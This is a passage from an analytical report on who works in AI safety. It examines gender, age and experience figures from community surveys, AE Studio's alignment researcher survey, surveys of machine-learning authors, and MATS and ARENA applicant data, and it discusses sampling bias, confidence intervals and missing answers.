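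Women were 11.7% of those who gave their gender in 2024, less than half the EA Survey's figure. The figure depends on how the question is worded, since only 8.4% of respondents said they were assigned female at birth. The median age was 31, the same as in the EA Survey, and 49% of respondents lived in the United States.

Unlike the published EA results, the LessWrong census reports how many people work or study in AI. There were 41 in 2024, or 15% of those who named a field, but the category doesn't separate safety researchers from people building more capable systems. If the 41 had the same gender balance as the whole sample, about five would be women, and one more or one fewer would change women's share of the group by more than 2 percentage points.

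The next census, the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), stayed open until early January 2026 and also invited people who felt only "rationalist adjacent". The draft plan, *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* (2025), allowed only three questions on work and education. The organiser intended to publish an analysis in late January 2026, but no results seem to have appeared.

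The blog Astral Codex Ten emails its survey to all subscribers. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 respondents, nearly three times as many as the 2024 EA Survey. About 5,500 ACX respondents agreed to make their answers public, so outsiders can cross-tabulate the data. To protect privacy, the public file rounds ages to the nearest ten years and removes the detailed ethnicity question and any country with fewer than ten respondents.

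*The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares readers of the ACX blog with the American public. The LessWrong census organiser preferred the ACX data for this comparison because the sample was larger, and treated both groups of readers as reasonable stand-ins for the rationalist community. The extra respondents are less useful for measuring the AI safety workforce, since subscribing to a general-interest blog is weak evidence of what a person does for work.

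The three surveys also share respondents. In 2024, 14.6% of the EA Survey's sample came from Astral Codex Ten, and 17% of respondents to the LessWrong survey had discovered LessWrong through that blog or its predecessor. Similar results across the surveys, such as the median age of 31, may therefore come partly from the same people answering more than one survey.

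## Direct surveys of alignment researchers

The simplest way to learn who works on AI safety is to survey them. Few organisations have done this, and most of their surveys asked about opinions rather than gender or age. The main exception is a survey of alignment researchers run by the software company AE Studio in spring 2024. Alignment research is the part of technical AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

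### AE Studio's 2024 survey

AE Studio ran two parallel surveys, one for technical alignment researchers and one for effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. About 125 people answered the first and about 250 the second. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, nearly all of them found the surveys through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which linked to a Google Form. AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. The form began with a few questions about the respondents, and the rest covered personality, moral values and opinions about the field.

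Men outnumbered women by almost 9 to 1 among the alignment researchers and by about 2 to 1 among the effective altruists. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, while most of the effective altruists were over 30. About 40% of the alignment researchers had been involved in the field for two years or more, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) repeats the 9 to 1 ratio but also describes the sample as 84% male. A 9 to 1 ratio would normally mean 90% men, but both figures fit if some respondents were non-binary or did not give a gender. In a sample of 125, 84% is 105 men. If 12 respondents were women, the ratio would be 8.75 to 1, and 8 people would be in neither group. Women would then be just under 10% of the whole sample and just over 10% of the men and women combined.

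AE Studio defined an eligible respondent as an alignment researcher with current grant funding. It donated $3,720 for the alignment survey, enough for 93 people at $40 each, so about a quarter of the sample either was ineligible or chose no charity. AE Studio generally kept everyone in its analysis and reports that stricter filters did not change the main results. The 9 to 1 ratio therefore seems to cover all respondents, including some who were ineligible.

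### How precise the ratio is

If the 125 respondents were a random sample, the standard formula would give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 15% for a share of 10%. That formula works less well when a share is close to zero. Statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval, which for a share p among n respondents is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 6% to 17%, or from 16 men per woman down to 5.

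Both intervals cover only random sampling error, not any bias from recruiting through two websites. The ratio of men to women in the sample equals the true ratio multiplied by how many times as likely men were as women to take part. If the true ratio were 4 to 1 (20% women), men would have been 2.25 times as likely as women to take part.

That is a big difference, but nobody can rule it out. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 11.7% of respondents who gave their gender were women, close to AE Studio's figure. A sample recruited largely from LessWrong could be about 10% women either because the field is or because LessWrong's users are.

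The survey is also more than two and a half years old, and the field has grown quickly. If the 10% figure was exactly right in spring 2024, the field has doubled since, and a quarter of the newcomers were women, women's share would now be 17.5%.

The survey itself shows a faint sign of such a change. A commenter writing for MATS, a training programme, said that its newest applicants were less heavily male than earlier ones, and asked whether the same was true of newer researchers in the survey. AE Studio replied that the ratio of men to women was about 5 to 1 with a cut-off of six months' experience and about 8 to 1 with a cut-off of one year, presumably among the people below each cut-off. With longer cut-offs it stayed at about 9 to 1.

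These groups are very small. About 75% of the sample had more than a year's experience, so roughly 31 people had less, and a ratio of 8 men to 1 woman among them means three or four women. The six-month group was even smaller. If it had 18 people, a ratio of 5 to 1 would mean three women, and replacing one of them with a man would make it 8 to 1.

### Whether the sample was too junior

In a comment under AE Studio's post, a LessWrong user who had started the survey and abandoned it called it long and complained of compulsory questions that seemed uninteresting. The user also thought that many researchers would ignore a for-profit newcomer they had never heard of. For these reasons, the user expected the people who finished to be those who valued their time less, and to tend to be junior, less involved and often not fully employed in the field. The user expected the "leaders" among them to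 run mostly small or informal organisations.

AE Studio responded that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, and pointed to the employers that respondents had named, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit research group. The survey took about 15 minutes, so the $40 donation worked out to about $160 an hour.

The reply is a good answer to the suggestion that the respondents were hobbyists, but it is weaker evidence that they weren't junior. A student on a short fellowship can also have funding, and 60% of the sample had been in the field for less than two years. An employer was listed if even one respondent named it, so the list shows the range of employers but not how many respondents worked at each. Several entries, such as AI Safety Camp and MATS, are training programmes. Google DeepMind, which has authors on more conference safety papers than OpenAI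 or Anthropic, is missing, but respondents could choose not to name their employer.

The donation may also have affected who responded. Of the 93 donations, 37 went to AI Safety Camp. One respondent wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the survey link had been shared in the camp's Slack workspace while the camp's funding was in doubt. The respondent had filled in the survey largely for the $40 donation, and was unsure whether they counted as an "alignment researcher". AE Studio replied that only 7 of its 124 respondents had said they were involved with the camp, and that the camp's public appeal for money could explain why so many respondents chose it.

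The net effect of these sampling biases on the measured gender ratio is unclear. If newer researchers are less heavily male, a sample with too many of them would overstate the share of women, but recruiting through LessWrong probably understates it.

### The dispute over the effective altruist sample

The team behind the EA Survey challenged AE Studio's other sample, which was of effective altruists. AE Studio had reported that they considered AI risk a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the EA Survey team said that its own data showed otherwise for committed members. AI risk and biosecurity ranked highest both among more than 500 people who worked for effective altruist organisations and among about 800 who worked directly on a cause.

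AE Studio replied that it had surveyed only people who spent more than five hours a week on a cause, and had asked how promising each cause was, not how much of the movement's resources each should get. The EA Survey team accepted that the questions differed, but did not accept that AE Studio's respondents were more committed, since the EA Survey's own sample contained a larger number of highly involved people.

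Part of the disagreement may come from how AE Studio divided its respondents. It sent technical alignment researchers to a separate survey, so its effective altruism survey missed many of the people most likely to put AI first. When a LessWrong commenter raised this problem, AE Studio replied that its key results held up when it filtered the data in different ways. However, filtering cannot add answers from people who never took the effective altruism survey.

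The same division affects the gender ratio. AE Studio's sample of effective altruists had about 2 men per woman, compared with 2.6 in the 2024 EA Survey. If alignment researchers made up a tenth of the movement and 10% of them were women, leaving them out would lower the ratio from 2.6 to about 2.4. Random variation in a sample of 250 could explain the rest of the difference.

### Surveys of leaders

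The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees in February 2026 and published results from the 59 who agreed. They asked about the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, when AI would be able to do most jobs, and which risks deserved more resources.

Rethink Priorities helped survey 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run effective altruism's community-building organisations. A shorter version of the survey sent to other organisations drew 7 replies. The questions covered funding, hiring and priorities, and most respondents were not AI safety researchers.

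The published results of both surveys cover opinions, not gender or age. Demographic data from these events would mostly reflect whom the organisers invited. One critic of the summit survey complained that the guests came largely from a single intellectual circle, and an organiser accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk. Rethink Priorities notes that the forum's organisers picked attendees with branding and funding decisions in mind. It also warns that an apparent change of opinion since the 2023 forum could be due to a different guest list.

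Unlike AE Studio, event organisers know exactly whom they invited, so they could publish a response rate and, if they record gender at registration, the gender balance of the whole guest list.

### Researcher surveys since 2024

No survey since AE Studio's seems to have published the gender and age of a new sample of AI safety researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. They were recruited mainly from attendees of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI who had published a paper or held a senior post, and otherwise through social media and searches for people who had written prominent papers. The questionnaire covers country, education, employer and experience, but not gender, age or ethnicity.

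Of the 93 respondents, 44 worked in North America, 41 in Europe and only 8 anywhere else. About 71% were in academia, and 7 worked in industry. Only 32 classed their main work as technical, while the rest studied governance, philosophy or the social side of AI. The industry share is probably small because respondents were recruited through a conference run by an academic association, which is a poor place to find company staff.

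In Bo and colleagues' sample, 85% of respondents reported at least two years' experience, compared with 40% of AE Studio's alignment researchers. This only weakly supports the complaint that AE Studio's sample was junior, because Bo and colleagues required most of their invitees to have a paper or a senior position. Their question also asked about research on AI in general, so a machine learning researcher who moved into safety last year could report ten years' experience.

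*Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research priorities in AI reliability and security, received 53 responses, fewer than its organisers had hoped for. They had contacted roughly equal numbers of experts in each research area, but the replies were spread unevenly across areas. Because the survey was anonymous and people may have forwarded it, the organisers could not tell how many of the replies came from the experts they had invited.

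For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the organiser emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Any figure for the safety researchers would therefore largely describe that fellowship's intake, whatever the response rate for the whole survey.

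*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) reports gender for people across AI as a whole. Of those who answered the question, 482 were women (64%), 239 were men and 32 were people of other genders. Women make up a much smaller share of AI researchers, so the survey's subject, its recruitment or both must have attracted them disproportionately. Other topics and recruitment channels can attract men in the same way.

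### Surveys drawn from lists of authors

Unlike AI safety, machine learning has a public list of many of its researchers, because the leading conferences name everyone whose paper they accept. Survey organisers can find email addresses, write to each author and count the replies.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers conducted in autumn 2019. The team contacted 3,030 researchers, most of them authors at two 2018 conferences and the rest participants in an earlier survey. One respondent in ten won a $250 gift card, and 524 people completed at least part of the survey. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) draw on the same survey, so similar gender figures in all three papers count as one result.

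The research group AI Impacts runs a larger series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports 738 respondents from two conferences for the 2022 survey and 2,778 from five conferences and a journal for the 2023 survey. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 authors individually in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. They kept the topic vague, paid respondents about $50 and sent many reminders. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed authors from the same six venues for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025).

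| Survey | Fielded | Who could answer | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE Studio's alignment survey | 2024 | Anyone who saw the link | About 125 | Unknown |
| Bo and colleagues | 2026 | Conference attendees, selected authors and people who saw a social media post | 93 | Unknown |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors from two conferences | 524 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Authors from six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
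| Dreksler and colleagues | 2024 | A random selection of authors from six venues | 582 | 6% |

None of these response rates is high, though AI Impacts cites an analysis that implies a rate of about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Dreksler and colleagues offered the same $50 as AI Impacts but got a much lower rate, which may be partly because their survey took a median of 30 minutes, about twice as long. The abandoned AE Studio questionnaire also suggests that longer surveys get fewer responses.

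A low response rate need not mean a large bias, and organisers with an author list can check by looking up people who did not reply. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had a 21% response rate, but it compared demographic data on 406 respondents and a random 399 non-respondents and ruled out a large bias on the traits it measured. The organisers of the 2019 survey looked up 446 non-respondents and found that 89% were men, compared with 91% of respondents. Weighting the two groups by size puts men at a little over 89% of the full list, so the survey's gender figure was off by less than 2 percentage points even though most people had not responded.

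Women's response rate was worse in the 2023 survey. Around one in ten of the authors invited were women, but they responded at only about 66% of the overall rate, which would make them about 7% of respondents. If female alignment researchers were equally reluctant to answer AE Studio's survey, the 10% female share of its respondents would correspond to about 15% of the researchers who saw the link. This is only an illustration of how much nonresponse alone could matter, since a forum post differs from a paid personal invitation.

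The 2019 check also found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia and that their work was cited less. *Skilled and Mobile* describes the academic skew as common in surveys of AI talent. In AI safety, where companies employ many researchers, this skew could badly distort estimates of career background.

These surveys already include some safety researchers. In 2019, 15% of respondents called themselves "very familiar" with AI safety, which the questionnaire explained as having worked on the topic. That would be about 79 people if everyone answered the question. However, the survey defined safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share from the AI safety community. Breaking down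 either group by gender would give figures for a small sample from a known list. AI Impacts suspects that safety researchers were keener than others to take part, so the sample could be biased.

### A list of AI safety researchers to sample from

A comparable list for AI safety would have to combine several sources. People who publish safety papers are the easiest to find, and staff pages, fellowship cohorts and grant records would add many who don't publish. The organiser would then need to merge duplicates, so that someone who appears in three sources gets one invitation and one chance of selection.

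The list would also include people who don't belong on it, such as authors who wrote one safety paper and moved on. A screening question, such as how many hours a week they spend on safety research, would identify those who replied. Some people on the list would be unreachable, and about 11% of the invitations Dreksler and colleagues sent for their survey bounced.

Suppose an organiser compiles 3,000 valid names, of whom 600, or 20%, are women. Everyone gets an invitation and 15% reply, but women reply at 66% of the overall rate, as in the 2023 survey. About 59 of the 450 replies come from women, so their share of the replies is 13%. The standard margin of error gives a range of 10% to 16%, which does not include the true figure of 20%.

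With a list, the organiser can find the mistake. She looks up a random 400 of the people who didn't reply and finds that about 21% are women. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

0.15 × 13% + 0.85 × 21% ≈ 20%

which is the right answer, provided that she can establish people's gender from public information. AE Studio could not have made this correction, because it had no record of who saw its posts and ignored them.

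Even a good list would miss people who appear in none of its sources, and the organiser would need to update it often because so many people in the field are new. Paying each of the 450 respondents $50 would cost $22,500. AE Studio gave away $10,280 across its two surveys, and AI Impacts has spent around $100,000 on payments, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than compiling the names.

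## Applicant and cohort statistics from training programmes

Training programmes, unlike most survey organisers, have a list of everyone who could have answered. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for 10 to 12 weeks, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 round. That is more people than took the 2024 EA Survey, and every applicant had to fill in a form. However, the form covers people who want to enter the field, most of whom don't get a place.

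Programmes also influence who enters the field. After its winter 2023–24 round, MATS observed that it was training about 60 scholars in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, so its choice of mentors might unintentionally change the field's mix of research.

### The selection funnel

A training programme shortlists some of its applicants and offers places to a few of them. Most of those with offers enrol, and the people who enrol in one round are that round's cohort. A phrase such as "the share of women at MATS" could refer to any of these groups.

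Applicants for MATS's summer 2026 cohort, numbered 10.0, went through three stages. A language model first rejected people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest on research ability, technical skill and soft skills. Those who got through applied to "streams", research groups led by one or more mentors, and each stream ranked the people it wanted. The counts below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

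| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an invitation to a test or interview, or a ranking | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list. The process was less orderly than the table suggests. MATS planned to send about 600 people to the streams based on their scores, but 804 got there. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the programme added 118 lower-scoring applicants to the shortlist. Another 14 people had failed the scoring stage but were trainees of Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs his own selection process. Streams ranked 57% of his trainees and 11% of the 118 lower-scoring applicants.

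Any of these steps can change the gender balance, even if nobody considers gender. For example, *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, accepted 63% of applicants who had heard of its course through LessWrong and 14% of those who came from LinkedIn advertisements. Selectors did not normally consider the source. Suppose 100 people had applied from each source, with 12 women among those from LessWrong and 50 among those from the advertisements. If BlueDot accepted men and women from the same source at the same rate, women would make up 31% of applicants but 19% of those accepted.

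Applicants' choice of track can have a similar effect. In cohort 10.0, MATS offered places to 6.4% of applicants to its empirical research track and 3.8% of applicants to policy and strategy. Applicants could choose several tracks, but suppose everyone chose just one of these two, and 80% of men and 50% of women chose empirical research. If each track made offers to men and women at the same rate, 5.9% of men and 5.1% of women would get offers overall.

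Some selected applicants can't attend, so a cohort can differ from the list of people with offers. ARENA, a London course that teaches machine learning skills for safety work, selected 35 people for its summer 2026 round, and 8 of them could not attend. MATS normally expects 40 hours a week in Berkeley or London. According to its *Summer 2025* page, it arranges US visas but offers no visa support for London, and it allows remote or part-time work case by case. Conditions like these may exclude people who have young children, can't leave a job or can't get a visa.

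### Gender in four MATS cohorts

The most detailed figures come from MATS (2026), a website of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. It names no author or publisher. The analyses use MATS's internal application records, with names removed, and recommend how MATS should choose its autumn 2026 cohort, so they were almost certainly written by someone working for MATS. A note that one form error was "saved to project memory" suggests an AI coding assistant did part of the work. The site is best treated as an internal working document, and its commentary does not always match its tables.

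MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the gender of applicants and of those who "passed the mentors' bar". The percentages in brackets are pass rates, and the last two columns are calculated from the counts.

| Cohort | Men who applied and passed | Women who applied and passed | Non-binary people who applied and passed | Women's share of applicants | Women's share of those who passed |
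|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 377, 31 (8.2%) | 126, 14 (11.1%) | 14, 2 | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 597, 42 (7.0%) | 228, 12 (5.3%) | 20, 2 | 27.0% | 21.4% |
| 9.0 (winter 2025–26) | 484, 45 (9.3%) | 205, 21 (10.2%) | 11, 2 | 29.3% | 30.9% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 918, 76 (8.3%) | 430, 30 (7.0%) | 25, 1 | 31.3% | 28.0% |

Women's share of applicants rose in every round, but their share of the people who passed went up and down. The second share is calculated from far fewer people, so if three of the men who passed in cohort 8.0 had been women, it would have been 26.8% instead of 21.4%. The pass data also mix two measures, since MATS recorded directly who passed in the last two cohorts but used a proxy for the first two. The table doesn't cover who received an offer or enrolled, so none of these percentages is the gender balance of a MATS cohort.

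MATS describes the outcomes for men and women as broadly comparable, because the confidence intervals for their pass rates overlap in every cohort. In cohort 10.0, for example, the interval for men is 6.7% to 10.2% and the interval for women is 4.9% to 9.8%. Overlap is only a rough test. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the gap between the rates is larger than chance would normally produce. It is better to calculate one interval for the gap itself. If the pass rates are p₁ among n₁ women and p₂ among n₂ men, it is approximately

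p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For cohort 10.0, women's pass rate was 1.3 percentage points below men's, with an interval from 4.3 points below to 1.7 points above. The interval includes zero, so the data show no clear difference, but it also includes a gap of 4.3 points, at which women would pass at about half the men's rate. With so little data, the lack of a clear difference does not prove that men and women had equal chances. If the true gap were 1.3 points, a study would need about 6,500 men and 6,500 women to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

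Across the four cohorts, 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) and 77 of 989 women (7.8%) passed. The interval for the gap puts the women's pass rate between 2.4 percentage points below the men's and 1.6 points above it. This rules out women passing at half the men's rate on average, but not at three quarters of it. The calculation assumes that each application came from a different person, which is not quite true. The average can also hide variation between cohorts. Women were 35% more likely than men to pass in cohort 7.0 and 25% less likely in cohort 8.0, though chance could explain both differences.

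MATS changed to a centralised and partly blinded review in cohort 10.0 and wanted to know whether this had affected outcomes by gender, but one round under the new process isn't enough to tell. MATS also recorded race, but considers those results harder to interpret because the groups are small and many answers are missing for cohort 9.0. Its eight comparisons between cohorts don't include age or country.

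### What the missing answers allow

All the gender percentages above exclude people whose gender MATS does not know. For cohort 10.0, MATS recorded a gender for 1,373 applicants. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications for that cohort, including seven duplicates, so gender is unknown for about 837, or 38%.

Without assuming anything about those 837, it is still possible to work out limits for the true share of women. If W is the number of recorded women, M the number of people with no recorded gender and N the total number of applicants, then

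lowest possible share = W ÷ N

highest possible share = (W + M) ÷ N

The share of women is lowest if nobody in the missing group is a woman and highest if everybody is. For cohort 10.0, it is between 19% (430 ÷ 2,210) and 57% (1,267 ÷ 2,210).

| Cohort | Completed applications | Gender unknown | Lowest possible share of women | Highest possible share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 878 | 361 (41%) | 14% | 55% |
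| 8.0 | 1,454 | 609 (42%) | 16% | 58% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 596 (46%) | 16% | 62% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 837 (38%) | 19% | 57% |

Unlike confidence intervals, these ranges would not narrow with a larger pool of applicants, but they would narrow if a higher proportion of applicants answered. They overlap so much that the counts alone don't show whether women's share of applicants rose.

These extremes are very unlikely, however. If between 20% and 40% of the people with no recorded gender in cohort 10.0 were women, women's true share of the cohort would be between 27% and 35%. If the 24.4% recorded for cohort 7.0 was right and the true share had not changed by cohort 10.0, only about 109 of the 837 people with no recorded gender would be women. That is 13%, less than half the share among people who answered. So women's share probably did rise, unless men became much more likely than women to leave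 the question blank.

Some applicants may have a blank for gender because they never saw the question, not because they refused to answer. MATS took gender from one set of form fields for cohort 7.0, another for 8.0 and 9.0, and a third for 10.0. The pass rates have the same weakness as the shares, since both cover only people with a recorded gender. MATS could find out how much the missing answers matter by contacting the people who have none recorded.

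### How a form can create a trend

The form's effect is more obvious in the education figures. MATS reports applicants' highest level of education for five cohorts. The last column, which totals each row, is not in the original.

| Cohort | Doctorate | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | **98%** |
| 7.0 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | **98%** |
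| 8.0 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | **98%** |
| 9.0 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | **101%** |
| 10.0 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | **75%** |

The recorded share of applicants with doctorates fell from 28% to 8% in 2026, but missing data may explain the drop. The number recorded fell from about 360 to about 180, while total applications rose by 71%. The education shares for the first four cohorts in the series add up to 100%, allowing for rounding, but those for cohort 10.0 add up to only 75%, so a quarter of its applicants have no recorded level of education. If all of them had doctorates, the doctoral share would be 33%, the highest in the series, so the true figure could be anywhere from 8% to 33%.

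A change in the question could have caused this. Cohort 10.0's form had a separate question about whether applicants were currently students, and people halfway through a doctorate may no longer have counted as doctoral. This explanation is a guess, but some change in how MATS collected or processed the answers is much more likely than a sudden loss of interest among people with doctorates.

In the table, the bachelor's share of applicants fell from 44% to 35%, and the doctoral share rose in every round until the one with the missing data. MATS's commentary on the table instead describes a slow trend towards applicants with fewer formal qualifications, in which the bachelor's share has grown and the doctoral share has shrunk modestly. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* repeats the mistake in its summary, which mentions slightly more applicants with only a bachelor's degree.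 MATS also makes a smaller error in its gender commentary, stating that the share of non-binary applicants has grown when it fell from 2.7% in cohort 7.0 to 1.8% in cohort 10.0.

Even complete answers can mislead if programmes count qualifications differently. In winter 2023–24, 10% of MATS scholars had a PhD, but 28% either had one or were studying for one. In ARENA's summer 2026 round, 12 of the 26 participants (46%) "held or were pursuing" doctorates. Comparing ARENA's 46% with MATS's 10%, rather than its 28%, would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two programmes.

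### Earlier rounds, mentors and research interests

In 2024, MATS reported that the ratio of men to women among applicants was 4.6 to 1 for winter 2023–24 and 2.6 to 1 for summer 2024. The table combines these figures with those for later cohorts. It leaves out non-binary applicants throughout, so its percentages for the later rounds are slightly higher than those given above.

| Round | Men per woman among applicants | Women's share of men and women |
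|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 4.6 | 18% |
| Summer 2024 | 2.6 | 28% |
| Winter 2024–25 (cohort 7.0) | 3.0 | 25% |
| Summer 2025 (cohort 8.0) | 2.6 | 28% |
| Winter 2025–26 (cohort 9.0) | 2.4 | 30% |
| Summer 2026 (cohort 10.0) | 2.1 | 32% |

In the longer series, the biggest rise in women's share came between the first two rounds. The 2026 analysis begins after that rise and happens to start from a low point. Between the summers of 2024 and 2026, women's share rose by only about 4 percentage points. It rose more across the winter rounds, from 18% to 30%.

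The 2026 analysis excludes the summer 2024 cohort (6.0) on the grounds that no demographic data was collected for it, yet MATS had already published a gender ratio for that cohort's applicants. Applicants may have given their gender on a separate form that never reached the later dataset. It isn't clear how many of the 1,184 applicants the ratio covers.

Changes in the subjects offered may explain part of the jump in 2024. After the winter 2023–24 round, in which 52% of scholars' final presentations included interpretability research, MATS planned to reduce interpretability's share and support mentors in AI governance. It later compared the research interests of 719 men and women who had applied for the next two rounds. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the exact computations inside a neural network, had the strongest skew towards men, and governance had the strongest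 skew towards women. Cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together, also attracted a larger percentage of women than of men. MATS suggested that the interpretability and governance results might reflect the gender balance of related fields. By its figures, men make up about 80% of software engineering and physics, and women about 60% of the humanities. Adding governance places may therefore attract more women to a programme even if the gender balance within each subject stays the same.

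MATS called governance the most "female-dominated" interest because it had the largest gap between the percentage of women interested in it and the percentage of men, but men could still outnumber women among those interested. For example, if 260 men and 100 women applied, and 20% of the men and 40% of the women were interested in governance, that would be 52 men and 40 women.

Women made up 20% of the winter 2023–24 scholars, compared with 18% of applicants. That is about 12 or 13 of the 63 scholars, while 11 would have matched the applicants' share. The difference is far too small to show that selection favoured women.

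The ratio of men to women among mentors was 12 to 1, or about 8% women. Mentors are established researchers, so this is closer to a figure for the existing workforce than the applicant data, and it is not far from AE Studio's 9 to 1. But MATS lists only 23 mentors for that winter, and no split of 23 men and women gives 12 to 1. Two women would make the ratio 10.5 to 1 and one would make it 22 to 1, so the published ratio may cover a slightly different group. MATS also chose these mentors for their research plans and experience, and 7 of the 23 had mentored in an earlier round, so adding up the mentors from every round would count some of them twice.

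### Acceptance rates and repeat applicants

Fellowships accept few applicants, and their acceptance rates depend on who is counted as an applicant. For summer 2025, MATS reports accepting 4.3% of the people who entered the first stage and about 7% of those who completed the whole application. With 98 fellows, the lower rate implies that about 2,280 people started. MATS received 1,454 completed applications, so roughly 800 people gave up partway, and the gender data includes none of them. The application is demanding. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on a MATS application, including tests, without getting a place.

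The table gives acceptance rates for three programmes. The last row comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

| Programme and round | Applications | Places | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 scholars | 15% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 fellows | 6.7% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |
| ARENA, January 2026 | About 370 | 34 selected | 9% |
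| ARENA, summer 2026 | 571 | 35 selected | 6% |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026 | 240 | 14 fellows | 5.8% |

Some rows count offers and others count people who took part. ARENA's report on its summer round gives two numbers, 30 offers in its summary and 35 people selected in the main text. Pivotal, another research fellowship, accepts about 3.5% of applicants. A comment under *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* contains a rough guess that acceptance rates across the field have hardly changed in two years, because programmes have grown along with demand. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The guess doesn't fit MATS, whose acceptance rate fell by more than half between winter 2023–24 and summer 2025.

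A programme's overall acceptance rate can also hide large differences within it. In winter 2023–24, individual MATS mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. When a programme accepts only one applicant in twenty, the applicant pool does little to limit the cohort's composition, which also depends on what the selectors were looking for. For example, 430 women are known to have applied for cohort 10.0, more than three times the number of places (126).

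Of the 2,200 applicants to cohort 10.0 who said whether they had applied to MATS before, 567 (26%) had, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Streams ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, so returning applicants made up 46% of the people ranked.

MATS attributes most of this advantage to the early stages and suggests that streams did not see returning applicants very differently from first-timers. Its figures only partly support that. Among people who reached the streams on the empirical track, 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers got a ranking, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The ratio of these rates fell from 2.4 to 1.8, but the gap in percentage points grew slightly. Returning applicants may have improved since their last attempt, or the weaker ones may not have tried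 again. MATS can't separate these explanations because applicants report only whether they have applied before, not when or how far they got.

Repeat applications inflate any total taken over several rounds. The four MATS pools from 7.0 to 10.0 add up to 5,838 applications. If 26% of the applicants in each of the last three rounds were returning, up to about 1,290 of those applications came from people already counted. The effect on composition is usually smaller. For example, if 600 men and 200 women apply in one round, and 300 of those men and 50 of those women reapply in the next alongside 600 new men and 200 new women, women are 25% of the people who ever applied but 23% of the applications. The problem could grow, because MATS moved to three rounds a year in autumn 2026, which gives people more chances to reapply. It also added tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organisations,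 which may also change the mix of applicants.

The same people also apply to several programmes. yeedrag applied to more than one in a single winter and advises others to polish their MATS answers, because most fellowships ask similar questions, so much of the text can be reused. Another post, *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, recommends rejection letters that redirect people, which would probably add to the overlap. The overlap makes acceptance rates a misleading measure of how hard it is to enter the field. If the same 1,000 people applied to five programmes with 40 places each, every programme would report a rate of 4%, but up to 200 people, or 20%, could get a place somewhere.

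Cohorts also overlap. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants in summer 2026 were already doing AI safety work or fellowships, a category that includes people who had recently finished another programme. Adding up the cohorts of MATS, ARENA and other programmes would therefore count some newcomers more than once, and nobody can calculate how many without a shared record of names.

### What other programmes publish

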